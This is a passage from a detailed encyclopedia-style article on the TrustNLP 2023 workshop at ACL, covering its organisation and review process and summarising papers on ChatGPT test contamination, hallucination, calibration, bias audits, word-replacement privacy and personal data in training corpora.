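# TrustNLP 2023: the Third Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing

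## What the workshop was, who ran it and who spoke

TrustNLP 2023, the Third Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing, was a one-day research meeting held in Toronto and online on 14 July 2023. Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that deals with human language, from machine translation to spotting abusive posts. To judge whether such a system is trustworthy, researchers consider not only its accuracy but also whether it treats groups of people alike, leaks private data, can be tricked, and produces true output. The workshop was part of ACL 2023, the 61st annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main scholarly society. It took place seven and a half months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT.

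### Workshops and their two kinds of paper

A workshop at an ACL conference is a small specialist meeting attached to the main one. Researchers who want to run one submit a proposal of at most four pages, and the conference's workshop chairs choose among the proposals. Under the Association for Computational Linguistics' *Joint Call for Workshop Proposals*, which covered three conferences in 2023, the organisers do nearly all the work. They publicise the event, recruit reviewers, select the papers and produce the proceedings, the volume of accepted papers. The Association pays for one invited speaker's registration, and the organisers pay all other costs.

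The Association also set the calendar, and for this edition the dates matter. Proposals were due on 15 November 2022, fifteen days before ChatGPT came out. Papers for workshops at ACL 2023 were due on 24 April 2023, so an author who wanted to test ChatGPT had less than five months to run the experiments and write them up. (These were standard dates. The Association asked organisers to depart from them only when absolutely necessary.)

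Authors could submit archival or non-archival papers. Archival papers go into the proceedings and count as publications. TrustNLP also takes non-archival papers, which authors present at the workshop but keep out of the proceedings, because the Association bars workshops from printing work that has appeared or will appear elsewhere. The call for papers for the first edition, *CFP* (Dhamala, 2021), let authors see their reviews before choosing between the two, and TrustNLP (2025) repeated the rule for the fifth. According to *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study of the whole series, every edition has had both tracks and has used double-blind review, in which reviewers and authors do not learn each other's names. Nine of the ten people who organised the 2023 workshop are among that study's thirteen authors, which makes it a good source on procedure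 but a less impartial one on how much the workshop mattered.

### Four terms

Developers train a large language model (LLM) on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. GPT-3 and ChatGPT are the LLMs that come up most often in the 2023 papers. Many tasks can take the form "continue this text", so a user can give an LLM a new task by describing it in a prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples.

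Models such as BERT, BART and PEGASUS also begin with training on general text. Researchers then fine-tune them, which means training them further on examples of one task, such as several thousand posts that people have marked as abusive or harmless. The fine-tuned model does little other than that task. These smaller pretrained models were the standard tools of NLP before ChatGPT, and many of the workshop's papers are about them.

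Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the later stage of training that turned LLMs into chat assistants. People rank several answers to the same prompt. In the usual version, developers train a second model to predict those rankings, then adjust the LLM until its answers score well with the second model. Raters don't always prefer true answers, so RLHF can produce a model that is agreeable but wrong.

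Hallucination is generated text that is false or that the source it should follow does not support. For example, if a news article never gives the mayor's age and a summary adds it, the summary contains a hallucination even if the age is correct.

### What the workshop was for

The organisers explained their purpose in the introduction to the printed volume, *The Third Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2023). They wrote that NLP researchers had found ways to make models fairer, safer or more protective of privacy, but had mostly pursued these goals one at a time, even though they can conflict. For example, a developer may need demographic information about users to meet a fairness goal, but meeting a privacy goal would mean withholding that information.

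Suppose a company wants to know whether its abuse filter wrongly blocks more posts by Black users than by white users. It has to compare the filter's error rates for the two groups, so it must know which users belong to each. If a rule stops the company from collecting data on race, it can't run this check. A partial solution is to use a method that needs no demographic labels. Kyra Yee and colleagues used a keyword-based method of this kind to measure unfair penalties in their audit of Twitter's abuse model, published in the Association's *Proceedings of the 3rd Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing (TrustNLP 2023)* (2023).

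The complaint and the example had both appeared, in much the same words, in the introduction to the first edition's volume, the Association's *TrustNLP* (2021). That introduction mentioned virtual assistants, recommendation systems and software for managing personal healthcare, to which the organisers added ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E in 2023.

Judging by the labels that Gupta and colleagues gave them, most papers in the 2023 volume addressed a single trust goal, which is the habit the organisers hoped to break. The study sorts papers under six trust dimensions (fairness, robustness, privacy, ethics and safety, truthfulness, explainability) and lets a paper carry more than one, but only two of the volume's 28 papers do. This is a rough test, because the labels rest on titles and abstracts and record only a paper's primary concerns. It also leaves out the non-archival track, where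 Ioana Baldini and colleagues studied this kind of overlap by asking whether a model that gives a seemingly prejudiced answer is biased or just brittle and overly sensitive to wording.

### The organisers and the sponsor

The front matter lists ten organisers, seven of them affiliated with Amazon Alexa AI, the research group behind Amazon's voice assistant. Ninareh Mehrabi, Jwala Dhamala, Apurv Verma, Anoop Kumar and Rahul Gupta list no other affiliation. Aram Galstyan (misspelled "Galystan" in the volume) also lists the University of Southern California, and Kai-Wei Chang also lists the University of California Los Angeles. The other three organisers are Anaelia Ovalle of the University of California Los Angeles, Trista Cao of the University of Maryland and Yada Pruksachatkun of Infinitus Systems.

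Seven of the ten organisers list Amazon as an affiliation, and Amazon also sponsored the event. Five of seven organisers listed the company in 2021, and two of six did in 2022. Pruksachatkun, Chang and Dhamala helped run all three editions.

| Edition | Date | Main conference | Organisers | Invited speakers | Papers in the ACL Anthology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 June | NAACL, online | 7 | 3 | 8 |
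| 2022 | 14 July | NAACL, Seattle | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| 2023 | 14 July | ACL, Toronto and online | 10 | 4 | 28 |

NAACL is the conference of the Association's North American chapter, and the ACL Anthology is the Association's online archive of papers. The Anthology's overview page, *Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing (TrustNLP)*, shows 9, 9 and 29 items for the three years, including each volume's front matter as one item.

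The counts of eight papers for 2021 and 2022 could each be nine. In 2021 the organisers wrote that they had accepted eleven papers, two of them non-archival, which should leave nine in print, but their table of contents lists eight. The printed contents for 2022, in the Association's *The 2nd Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2022), list nine papers, but the last, on a method called ER-TEST, is missing from the Anthology's record, the Association's *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing (TrustNLP 2022)* (2022). A difference of one paper does not affect the comparison with 2023.

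### How papers got in

The organisers received 57 submissions for the 2023 workshop, accepted 41 (72%) and printed 28 of those in the proceedings. They did not say how many of the 57 were submitted for the proceedings, so the acceptance rate for archival papers cannot be calculated.

The organisers' count of accepted papers leaves 13 outside the proceedings, but the conference's online page for the workshop, the Association's *TrustNLP*, lists 16 besides the 28 in the volume, for a total of 44. The extra three are unexplained. Two of the 16, on finding annotation errors and on removing demographic information from a model's internal representations, were also in *Findings of ACL*, the conference's companion volume, according to their abstracts. In 2025 TrustNLP took papers of that kind through a separate form, with a deadline after the main round of decisions. If it did something similar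 in 2023, papers could have been added after the organisers' count, but that is a guess, and these two would not account for all three.

By either count, about a third of the papers at the workshop are not in its proceedings. Some of these missing papers directly concern LLMs, including two on the privacy of the examples that users put into prompts.

The front matter lists a programme committee of 29, four of them also organisers. In its call for proposals, the Association advised workshops to find enough reviewers to give each paper three reviews without committing anyone to more than three papers. That requires as many reviewers as submissions, and TrustNLP had about half as many. Papers may still have received three reviews each, because some authors attached reviews from another venue, as both *Findings* abstracts show, and committee members may have taken on more than three papers. Committee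 members Stefan Arnold, Sasha Luccioni and Pranav Narayanan Venkit also have papers in the volume, and Arnold has two. Double-blind review exists partly for situations like this, though reviewers in a narrow subfield can often guess who wrote a paper.

### The day

The programme began at nine with ten minutes of opening remarks. Hal Daumé III and Ramprasaath R. Selvaraju gave the first two keynotes, and Rachel Rudinger gave the third at eleven, after a coffee break. A 50-minute poster session followed. After lunch there was a keynote by Sunipa Dev, a 50-minute panel discussion and 70 minutes of talks by authors. The closing session, at ten past five, included the best paper announcement.

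The four invited speakers had 40 minutes each, or 160 in total, while all the authors shared 120. The workshop's growth had changed the format since 2021, when all eight printed papers were presented in two hours of talks and there was also an hour for posters. With more than 40 papers in 2023, most authors must have presented only in the poster session.

The published programme does not list the keynote titles, the panellists or the prize winner, and web searches have not found them. What the speakers said in Toronto is therefore unknown, and their other work can only suggest why the organisers might have invited them.

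Daumé was a professor of computer science at the University of Maryland, where he led a government-funded institute on trustworthy AI, and a researcher at Microsoft. Eight weeks after the workshop he gave a talk at Maryland, *Trust in the Absence of Verifiability* (Daumé 2023), though no evidence links it to his July keynote. According to its abstract, he argued that trust starts to matter only when people cannot easily check whether a model's claim is false. This led him to ask how far an LLM's knowledge complements what people already know, and whether the LLM can itself supply the information they lack.

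Selvaraju's best-known work is about images. He was first author on the 2017 Grad-CAM paper, which introduced an explainability method that marks the regions of an image that most influenced a model's decision. Explainability was one of the workshop's themes from the start.

Rudinger, also at the University of Maryland, had studied gender bias in coreference resolution, the task of deciding whom a pronoun refers to. A biased system might link "he" to a surgeon more readily than "she", even when the rest of the sentence is the same. CS 288 (2023), a set of university lecture slides from April of that year, cites her 2018 paper on the subject as evidence of bias in NLP.

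Dev had served on the workshop's programme committee in 2022. By 2023 she was a research scientist at Google, and Google Research's *Sunipa Dev* lists her in its Ethical AI team, where she audits LLMs and other systems for fairness and transparency. In the abstract of an earlier seminar, *Towards Inclusive and Socially Aware Language Technologies*, Dev (2022) wrote that language models pick up human biases from the text they learn from and can amplify them. She divided the resulting harms into representational harm, in which a system spreads stereotypes about a group, and allocational harm, in which the group gets worse service or fewer opportunities. Part of her research dealt with harms to queer and non-binary people, as Catahan (2022) reported for Google in *Reducing gender-based harms in AI with Sunipa Dev*.

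## Papers on hallucination, confidence and testing ChatGPT

### Had ChatGPT already seen the test?

Data contamination happens when test questions get into a model's training data. The model can then score well on them without being equally good at new ones. OpenAI did not publish ChatGPT's training data, so outsiders could not check for contamination directly. In *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?*, Aiyappa, An and colleagues (2023) also warned that researchers might contaminate the model themselves by typing a test into it.

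For the RLHF stage of ChatGPT's training, OpenAI used a sample of the prompts users had sent it. If a researcher asks ChatGPT to label 2,000 test tweets, some of them may end up in OpenAI's next sample. The model can then learn the correct labels even if the researcher never provided them, because a person ranking its answers will tend to put the correct one first. Aiyappa and colleagues also cite evidence that a model can benefit from seeing text of the same kind as the test, even without labels.

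They looked for signs of this in stance detection, which means deciding whether a text is for, against or neutral towards a named target. For example, a tweet expressing hope that young American women can be proud of the first woman president counts as favouring Hillary Clinton. Bowen Zhang, Daijun Ding and Liwen Jing had run two such tests on an early version of ChatGPT and posted their paper on 30 December 2022. OpenAI then updated the model several times. Aiyappa and colleagues gave two later versions the same tests, with the same prompt, to see whether the scores had gone up.

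The first test, part of SemEval 2016 Task 6, has 860 tweets about Clinton, the feminist movement and the legalisation of abortion. The second, P-Stance, has 2,157 tweets about Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders. ChatGPT had no public programming interface at the time, so the team entered the SemEval tweets by hand, at about 40 an hour. By the time they decided to add P-Stance, OpenAI had replaced the 30 January version, so they could run that test only on the 13 February version.

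The table gives micro-F scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of the model's "favour" and "against" labels that are right with the share of the true ones it finds.

| ChatGPT version | Clinton | Feminist movement | Abortion | SemEval average | P-Stance average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (Nov. or Dec. 2022) | 79.5 | 68.4 | 58.2 | 68.7 | 81.5 |
| 30 January 2023 | 87.8 | 83.2 | 72.4 | 81.2 | not run |
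| 13 February 2023 | 82.9 | 75.9 | 65.6 | 74.8 | 82.2 |

On SemEval, the January version beat the first by 12.46 points and the February version beat it by 6.1. On P-Stance, the February version gained only 0.74 points according to the paper, though averaging the listed scores gives 0.68.

This is some evidence against the contamination hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues had run both tests on the first version, so if typed-in questions were raising the scores, both scores should have risen. P-Stance had less room to improve because it started higher, but that explains only part of the gap. The Clinton tweets in SemEval and the Sanders tweets in P-Stance started almost level, at 79.5 and 79.4, yet by February the Clinton score had risen 3.4 points and the Sanders score 0.3. A difference in the prompts may matter more. The SemEval prompt offered "neutral" as a third choice and the P-Stance prompt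 did not, so a version that had become better at deciding when to answer "neutral" would improve only on SemEval, even without contamination.

The fall from January to February is also evidence against contamination, since by then Aiyappa and colleagues had entered the SemEval tweets a second time. They offer several possible reasons for the fall. In January they entered many tweets in one chat session, so earlier tweets could influence later answers, whereas in February each tweet had its own session. The newer version may also have lost some of what it had learned, or become more diplomatic.

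Even the size of the gains is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues reported two scores whose definitions seem equivalent, so Aiyappa and colleagues had to guess which was micro-F. If they guessed wrong, the SemEval gains shrink to 11.2 and 4.8 points. By macro-F, which averages the scores for "favour" and "against", the February gain was only 1.89. The team also didn't ask each question several times, so it is unknown how much the scores vary between runs.

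Aiyappa and colleagues conceded that their result "cannot prove nor disprove" contamination. But they argued that, regardless of the experiment, outsiders can't rule out contamination in a closed model that keeps changing. They asked developers to document contamination, let others inspect training data for it, and keep users' test questions out of training. They also pointed to the "canary string" in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. Developers can use this distinctive run of characters, placed in the test files, to filter the files out of their training data. If a model assigns the string an unusually high probability, it was probably trained on the files.

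One way to reduce the risk of contamination is to test models on material too new for them to have seen. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fabricated tables of results in scientific papers, takes its genuine tables only from NLP papers posted in the month before collection. That left 1,012 usable papers. This method needs no help from the model's developer, but a later model may have seen the papers, so testing it requires a new set. The method also can't show whether an older score, such as ChatGPT's in 2023, was inflated.

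### Training summarisers to hallucinate less

*Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning* (Chern, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addresses hallucination in news summaries. It studies BART and PEGASUS, which are smaller pretrained models, not chat assistants. Developers usually train such a model to make one reference summary of each article more probable, which does not teach it which of its own summaries are accurate. Chern and colleagues therefore generated several candidate summaries of each article, ranked them with an automatic factuality metric, and added a training penalty for probabilities that did not match the ranking.

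The penalty is called a contrastive loss. If S₁ is the candidate that the metric rates highest, S₂ the next, and so on, then:

loss = sum over all pairs with i < j of max(0, f(Sⱼ) − f(Sᵢ) + (j − i))

Here f(S) is the log probability the model gives to summary S, adjusted for length. It is negative, and values closer to zero mean a more probable summary. Each pair of candidates adds to the loss unless the better one's f(S) is higher by at least their difference in rank.

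Take three candidates with f equal to −1.0, −0.6 and −1.5, listed from most to least factual:

- The model finds the second candidate more probable than the first, which is the wrong way round. This pair adds −0.6 + 1.0 + 1 = 1.4.
- The first and third are in the right order, but the first leads by 0.5 and needs to lead by 2. This pair adds 1.5.
- The second leads the third by 0.9 and needs to lead by 1, so this pair adds 0.1.

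The total is 3.0. Training reduces it by making the first candidate more probable and the third less probable. The second candidate's effects in the two pairs cancel, so the loss doesn't favor raising or lowering its probability. Chern and colleagues gave this loss 100 times the weight of the ordinary one and needed only 1,000 training articles from each dataset.

They tried two factuality metrics. BARTScore uses a separate BART model to measure how probable the summary is, given the article. DAE scores how well each grammatical link between words in the summary is supported and takes the lowest score. For comparison, they trained a third model with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with the reference summary.

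An expert then read summaries of 100 articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset and 200 from XSUM, whose summaries are one sentence long and reuse less of the article's wording. A summary counted as factual only if everything in it was in the article.

| Dataset | Metric used in training | Share judged factual | ROUGE-1 | Relevance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | ROUGE | 0.76 | 45.75 | 4.17 |
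| CNN/Daily Mail | BARTScore | 0.99 | 41.07 | 3.96 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DAE | 0.99 | 42.20 | 4.04 |
| XSUM | ROUGE | 0.38 | 47.28 | 3.25 |
| XSUM | BARTScore | 0.51 | 41.85 | 3.50 |
| XSUM | DAE | 0.50 | 44.38 | 3.29 |

These gaps are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of articles. The single annotator is a bigger worry, because without a second one we can't tell how much the judgements depend on who made them. The comparison also lacks a model with ordinary training. A summary's ROUGE score rises when it matches the reference, even on details that aren't in the article, so some of the difference could come from the ROUGE-trained model being worse than an ordinary one. That model's higher ROUGE scores are expected, since it was trained on ROUGE.

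The better models may simply be copying more. A summary made of sentences copied from the article would pass the expert's test every time, and BARTScore is likely to rate copied text highly. The results fit this explanation. The near-perfect scores came on CNN/Daily Mail, where summaries stay close to the article's wording, and relevance fell slightly there, as it might if a model copied accurate but less important sentences. Training on BARTScore alone also raised the DAE score on that dataset from 36 to 89, almost as high as training on DAE itself. Copying would produce that increase, but so would a real improvement in accuracy. Chern and colleagues could have settled this by counting how many word sequences each summary shares with its article, but they report no such measure. For many readers a copied summary would still be better than an invented one, but it would be a smaller advance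 than teaching a model to paraphrase accurately.

### Agreement between prompts as a measure of confidence

About half the XSUM summaries contained something that was not in the article, even after training on factuality. With error rates this high, users need to know which outputs to doubt. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Researchers often measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the gaps.

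LLMs assign a probability to each answer, but that probability depends on the wording of the prompt and may not match the model's accuracy. In *Strength in Numbers*, Portillo Wightman, Delucia and Dredze (2023) ask the same question in several wordings and measure how far the answers agree. Suppose ten wordings of a multiple-choice question produce B eight times, A once and C once. The method chooses the most common answer, B, with a confidence of 0.8. If the wordings instead produced B four times and A and C three times each, the answer would still be B, but with a confidence of only 0.4.

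With ten prompts, confidence can change only in steps of 0.1, and people are slow to write more, so Portillo Wightman and colleagues also used a language model to generate paraphrases. Their released code includes a second scoring rule based on the Rand index, a statistic that counts agreement between pairs. They tested the approach on ten multiple-choice datasets with three models, T0, FLAN-T5 and GPT-3. It gave better-calibrated confidence than the probability of the answer to a single prompt. The drawback is that each question has to go through the model many times.

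Khatun and Brown (2023), in *Reliability Check*, asked a GPT-3.5 model about 1,268 statements, including facts, conspiracy theories, common misconceptions and stereotypes. They asked about each statement in four ways. The plainest prompt was "Is this true?" The others added "in the real world", appealed to belief in scientific knowledge, or began "I think" and asked whether the user was right. About half the statements had a known truth value. On these, the model was wrong 15% of the time with the plainest prompt and 9% with the scientific one. But the scientific prompt also led the model to reject some true statements for lack of evidence, even though it supplied that evidence under other prompts.

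The probability of a single answer gave little warning of these errors. In every category at least 88% of the yes-or-no answers had a probability above 97.5%, yet 26% of the answers about misconceptions were wrong. At least 40 of those 102 wrong answers must therefore have had a probability above 97.5%. Disagreement between wordings would have exposed only some of the errors. Under all four prompts the model wrongly agreed that astronauts seem weightless because they are so far from Earth that its pull is negligible, so a confidence score based on agreement would have been 100%.

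Khatun and Brown also found that the model's answer could change with the length it was allowed. When their settings limited it to a single "yes" or "no", it denied that Earth is the only known planet to support life. When the settings allowed a few sentences, it said "yes" to three of the same four prompts.

Models newer than GPT-3 still make confident, consistent errors. MIT News noted in March 2026 that giving a model the same prompt repeatedly measures its self-confidence, and that even the best models can be confidently wrong. One remedy is to compare different models, which may not make the same mistakes. *Influences on LLM Calibration*, a 2025 study of 12 LLMs, trained a separate model to estimate confidence from several LLMs' answers and found that using agreement between the LLMs improved calibration on four datasets.

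*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that even a well-calibrated method can give confidence scores that shift with small changes to the prompt, so its scores can be right on average but of little use for a particular answer. Asking a model how sure it is has not solved this problem. Across 30 models and 10 tasks, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the confidence a model expresses in words only weakly matches its internal signals on individual answers. Models tuned to follow instructions often remained overconfident.

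### Detecting false answers and machine-written papers

Lee, Arockiaraj and Jin (2023), in *Linguistic Properties of Truthful Response*, asked whether a program could spot an untruthful answer from its style, without checking its claims. They measured 220 features, such as the number of adjectives and the variety of words, in the answers that four sizes of GPT-3 gave to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. A classifier trained on these features labelled answers from Davinci, the largest model, with 75.6% accuracy.

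That result is less promising than it sounds. Of Davinci's 836 answers, 642 were untruthful, so a program that called every answer untruthful would be right about 77% of the time. For the other three sizes, too, the classifier scored within about two or three points of that strategy. The individual features were also weak, and the best had a correlation of only 0.11 with truthfulness.

Accuracy fell to between 24% and 26% when Lee and colleagues trained the classifier on TruthfulQA and tested it on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, or the other way round. Random guessing would get about half right. The classifier probably did worse because it had mostly learned which label was more common in its training set. About 23% of Davinci's TruthfulQA answers were truthful, so labelling them all truthful would score 23%, close to the lower of the two results. Lee and colleagues acknowledge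 that the data were skewed and that the detector often favoured one label. Their experiment does not establish whether untruthful answers have a recognisable style.

The make-up of the test set matters just as much in *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction* (Mosca, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023), a study of machine-written scientific papers. The team collected 16,000 real papers and 13,000 generated ones, using only the abstract, introduction and conclusion of each, and trained detectors to tell them apart. The generators ranged from SCIgen, a 2005 program that fills grammatical templates with computer-science jargon, to ChatGPT.

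| Detector | Familiar generators and real papers | GPT-3 papers, none seen in training | Real papers extracted in a different way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 99.96% | 25.9% | 99.07% |
| Galactica | 98.3% | 24.6% | 95.8% |
| RoBERTa | 86% | 23% | 76% |

The middle column contains only generated papers, so these detectors passed roughly three out of four as real. They had learned to recognise particular generators, and this did not carry over to GPT-3's writing. After 1,200 GPT-3 papers were added to its training data, the RoBERTa detector caught all the GPT-3 papers in the test. But its accuracy on the real papers in the last column fell from 76% to 36%, so it now called most genuine papers fake. Galactica did better with the same addition, catching 70% of the GPT-3 papers and still recognising 92% of the real ones.

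*A Benchmark Dataset to Distinguish Human-Written and Machine-Generated Scientific Papers*, by Abdalla, Malberg and colleagues, is a later, extended and revised version of the study. Detection research has since begun to examine the evidence papers report as well as their prose. The fabricated papers in *TAB-AUDIT* match the genuine ones in field and format, so a detector can't succeed just by relying on differences in subject or period.

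## Papers on bias, privacy and attacks

### Harmless tweets that Twitter's model penalised

If an abuse detector on a social network flags a harmless post (a false positive), fewer people may see it. Earlier research had found that abuse detectors make this error more often with posts by or about Black people, women and LGBTQ people. In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern in a model that their employer, Twitter, used on English tweets.

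The model gave each tweet a score from 0 to 1 for "marginal abuse", which is hostile content at the edge of what Twitter's rules allowed. Twitter left high-scoring tweets up but stopped recommending them to people who did not follow the author.

To find the false positives without demographic data, Yee and colleagues compared the model's decisions with the majority view of five human reviewers. They then trained a simple second model to predict, from the words in a tweet, whether it was one of them. The 350 words with the most weight, out of 6,313, indicated where the abuse model went wrong. They included:

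- identity terms such as "gay", "muslim", "black" and "deaf";
- slurs that the targeted group had reclaimed;
- words such as "racist", which people often use to object to abuse;
- names of countries, and political and sexual terms;
- swear words that carry no insult, as in "I saw his ass at the store yesterday".

Keywords show what a tweet mentions but not who wrote it, so the audit can't establish whether Twitter held back more harmless tweets by Black users than by white users. The count of false positives also depends on the reviewers, because it leaves out any tweet whose reclaimed slur they wrongly marked as abuse.

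Twitter had chosen many of its training examples because an existing model gave them high scores or because users were likely to report them, so abusive uses of a keyword were overrepresented. To correct this, Yee and colleagues added about 46,000 randomly chosen tweets containing the problem keywords, leaving out the political and sexual ones. Most were harmless, but about 8,000 were abusive.

For each keyword, they estimated the probability that a random abusive tweet without the keyword would score higher than a random harmless tweet with it. A perfect model would get 1. Retraining cut the gap between the best and worst keywords, which depends on only two keywords, from 0.317 to 0.264. A measure of the spread across all keywords barely changed, from 0.063 to 0.062. Scores improved for some keywords and got worse for others, and the team could not explain why. They judged the retrained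 model better overall but called the fairness gains minimal.

### Gender-bias measures that disagree

Some of Yee's keywords were rare in the test data, such as "privileged", which appeared in only 79 tweets. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues, 2023) examined how far bias scores from small samples can be trusted.

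They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to predict which of 28 occupations a person has from a short biography. From a dataset of about 400,000 biographies, they drew 50 random samples at each of four sizes (10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000) and trained a model on each, 200 in all. They then compared women and men on three measures. For surgeons, these are:

- group parity: the share of all women whom the model labels as surgeons, compared with the share of all men;
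- true positive rate: the share of actual surgeons whom the model labels as surgeons, for each gender;
- predictive parity: the share of people labelled as surgeons who really are surgeons, for each gender.

The gap is the women's figure minus the men's, so a negative gap indicates bias against women. An invented example shows how the three can conflict:

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
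| People in the test | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Actual surgeons | 20 | 80 | |
| Labelled as surgeons | 15 | 90 | |
| Correctly labelled as surgeons | 12 | 64 | |
| Group parity | 1.5% | 9% | −7.5 points |
| True positive rate | 60% | 80% | −20 points |
| Predictive parity | 80% | 71% | +9 points |

Measures of bias can conflict, as when two indicate bias against women and one indicates bias against men. Jourdan and colleagues found such conflicts for nurses, poets and architects, among others, even with 120,000 biographies. Removing gender cues did not resolve the conflicts. When they changed every first name to "Camille" and gave everyone the same gendered words, the model labelled more women as surgeons and physicians, which moved group parity and the true positive rate in women's favour but predictive parity in men's.

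In most samples of 10,000 biographies, the true positive rate was lower for women surgeons than for men, but in some it was higher. Each sample included 51 women surgeons, about 15 of whom were in the 30% used for testing. One changed prediction would therefore move their rate by six or seven percentage points.

Jourdan and colleagues recommend group parity for small samples because it varied least. It was stable partly because surgeons are rare, so the share of surgeons is small for both genders. Group parity would also show a gap for a perfectly accurate model, because more men than women in the dataset are surgeons. More usefully, they also recommend training several models on different samples, reporting how much the scores vary, and using more than one measure.

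### Disability, stereotypes and first names

Sentiment tools rate how positive or negative a text is. TextBlob, a widely used one, scored "My neighbour is a tall person" at 0 and "My neighbour is a blind person" at −0.5. Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, built 1,920 test sentences to measure this effect in four sentiment tools and two toxicity detectors. Everyday terms such as "deaf" and "blind" lowered TextBlob's score by 0.21 on average. Clinical terms such as "hearing loss" left it unchanged but lowered the score of another tool, VADER, by 0.25. VADER uses a word list, so it may be counting "loss" as a negative word.

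Venkit and colleagues reported significant bias in all six systems, but the evidence of bias in Google's sentiment tool is weak. Disability terms lowered its score by 0.02 to 0.04, while ordinary adjectives such as "new" and "big" lowered it by 0.05.

A tool that treats "blind" as an insult causes what Dev called representational harm. Saghar Hosseini and colleagues proposed a way to measure such harm in language models and applied it to 24 models and 13 marginalised groups. According to their abstract in ACL's *Proceedings of the 3rd Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2023), the results correlated with most existing measures of gender bias. This is stronger evidence for using the measure on gender than on the other groups. They also found that making a network deeper rather than wider reduced the harm in some model families.

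Sullam Jeoung and colleagues tested whether changing only a person's first name alters a model's answers to questions about everyday social situations. Rare names led to different answers from common ones. A model could therefore treat people from a minority differently because their names are rare in its training data, even if it has learned no stereotype about them.

### Replacing words to protect their author

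A company may want to train a model on customers' messages without revealing what any of them wrote. One approach is to replace each word with a random word of similar meaning. It relies on an embedding, which gives every word a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. Arnold, Yesilbas and Weinzierl (2023), in *Driving Context into Text-to-Text Privatization*, set out to improve a 2020 method by Oluwaseyi Feyisetan and colleagues that works as follows:

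1. Look up the word's vector.
2. Add random noise to it.
3. Return the word whose vector is nearest to the result.

A little noise might change "doctor" to "physician", while more noise might change it to an unrelated word. Sometimes the nearest word is still "doctor", so the word doesn't change.

The method's guarantee is called metric differential privacy. Let M be the method, w and w′ any two words it might receive, and v any word it might return. Then:

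P[M(w) = v] / P[M(w′) = v] ≤ e^(ε · d(w, w′))

Here d is the distance between the two words' vectors, and ε is the privacy budget, with a smaller ε meaning more noise. If the ratio is close to 1, someone who sees v learns little about whether the original word was w or w′.

In the embedding that Arnold and colleagues built, two words are about 1.055 apart on average. For two words at that distance, a given output v is at most 2.9 times as likely to result from one as from the other when ε = 1. At ε = 10 the limit is about 38,000, which is almost no protection. Unlike in ordinary differential privacy, the limit grows with the distance between the words, so the method hides an author's choice among similar words better than it hides what the text is about.

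A word with more than one meaning, such as "bank", makes the output less useful, though it does not break this guarantee. The embedding has a single vector for both the side of a river and the place that holds money. Arnold and colleagues ran the method on "bank" 500 times, half in a sentence about walking by a river and half in one about depositing money. The replacements were a mix of geographical and financial words for both sentences.

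They therefore gave each sense its own vector. They grouped each word's 200 nearest neighbours into clusters, one per sense, which produced 248,218 senses for 95,670 words. Before adding noise, the revised method averages the vectors of the surrounding words and picks the sense closest to that average. The replacements for "bank" then formed two distinct groups, one for each meaning.

To see whether this helped, they trained BERT on privatised text to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, a task where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was 68.9% with the original text, 60.1% with the old method and 64.2% with the new one. (The abstract's 6.05% improvement is this 4.2-point gain divided by 68.9%.) Across eight other language tasks, the new method raised the average score from 0.54 to 0.61, compared with 0.81 without privacy.

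Some of the gain may come from weaker noise. Arnold and colleagues matched the two methods on practical signs of privacy, such as how often a word stayed unchanged, rather than on the privacy budget ε, so the new method could use an ε about ten times as large. It also did better on one set of word pairs without context, where choosing a sense can't help. The correlation between the replacements' similarity and people's ratings of the original words rose from 0.070 to 0.084. Proportionally, that gain is nearly as large as the one on pairs with context, where the correlation rose from 0.191 to 0.236.

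Neither method preserved grammar. At the stricter privacy setting, BERT did no better than chance at recognising grammatical sentences after training on either kind of privatised text. Arnold's other paper in the volume, *Guiding Text-to-Text Privatization by Syntax*, suggests that this happened because the replacements were almost all nouns. Steering the method towards replacements of the same grammatical category as the originals improved performance on later tasks by up to 4.66%.

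Methods that treat words one at a time also leave clues in the surrounding text that an LLM may be able to use to reconstruct the original. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) addresses this weakness.

### Personal information in training data

Much of the text that developers train LLMs on comes from the web, and nobody has replaced its private words. Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, searched two large collections, C4 and the Pile. They used Presidio, a Microsoft tool that combines search patterns with machine learning, and a set of search patterns of their own. They then checked 200 of each tool's detections in C4 for every type of information. Multiplying the number of detections by the share that were real gives a rough total for C4:

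| Type | Presidio detections | Share real | Estimated total, Presidio | Estimated total, own patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 19.6 million | 95.5% | 18.7 million | 15.1 million |
| Email address | 9.1 million | 99% | 9.0 million | 6.5 million |
| IP address | 1.9 million | 26% | 490,000 | 550,000 |
| International bank account number | 4,777 | 98.5% | 4,700 | 4,000 |
| Credit card number | 61,405 | 2.5% | 1,500 | 1,700 |
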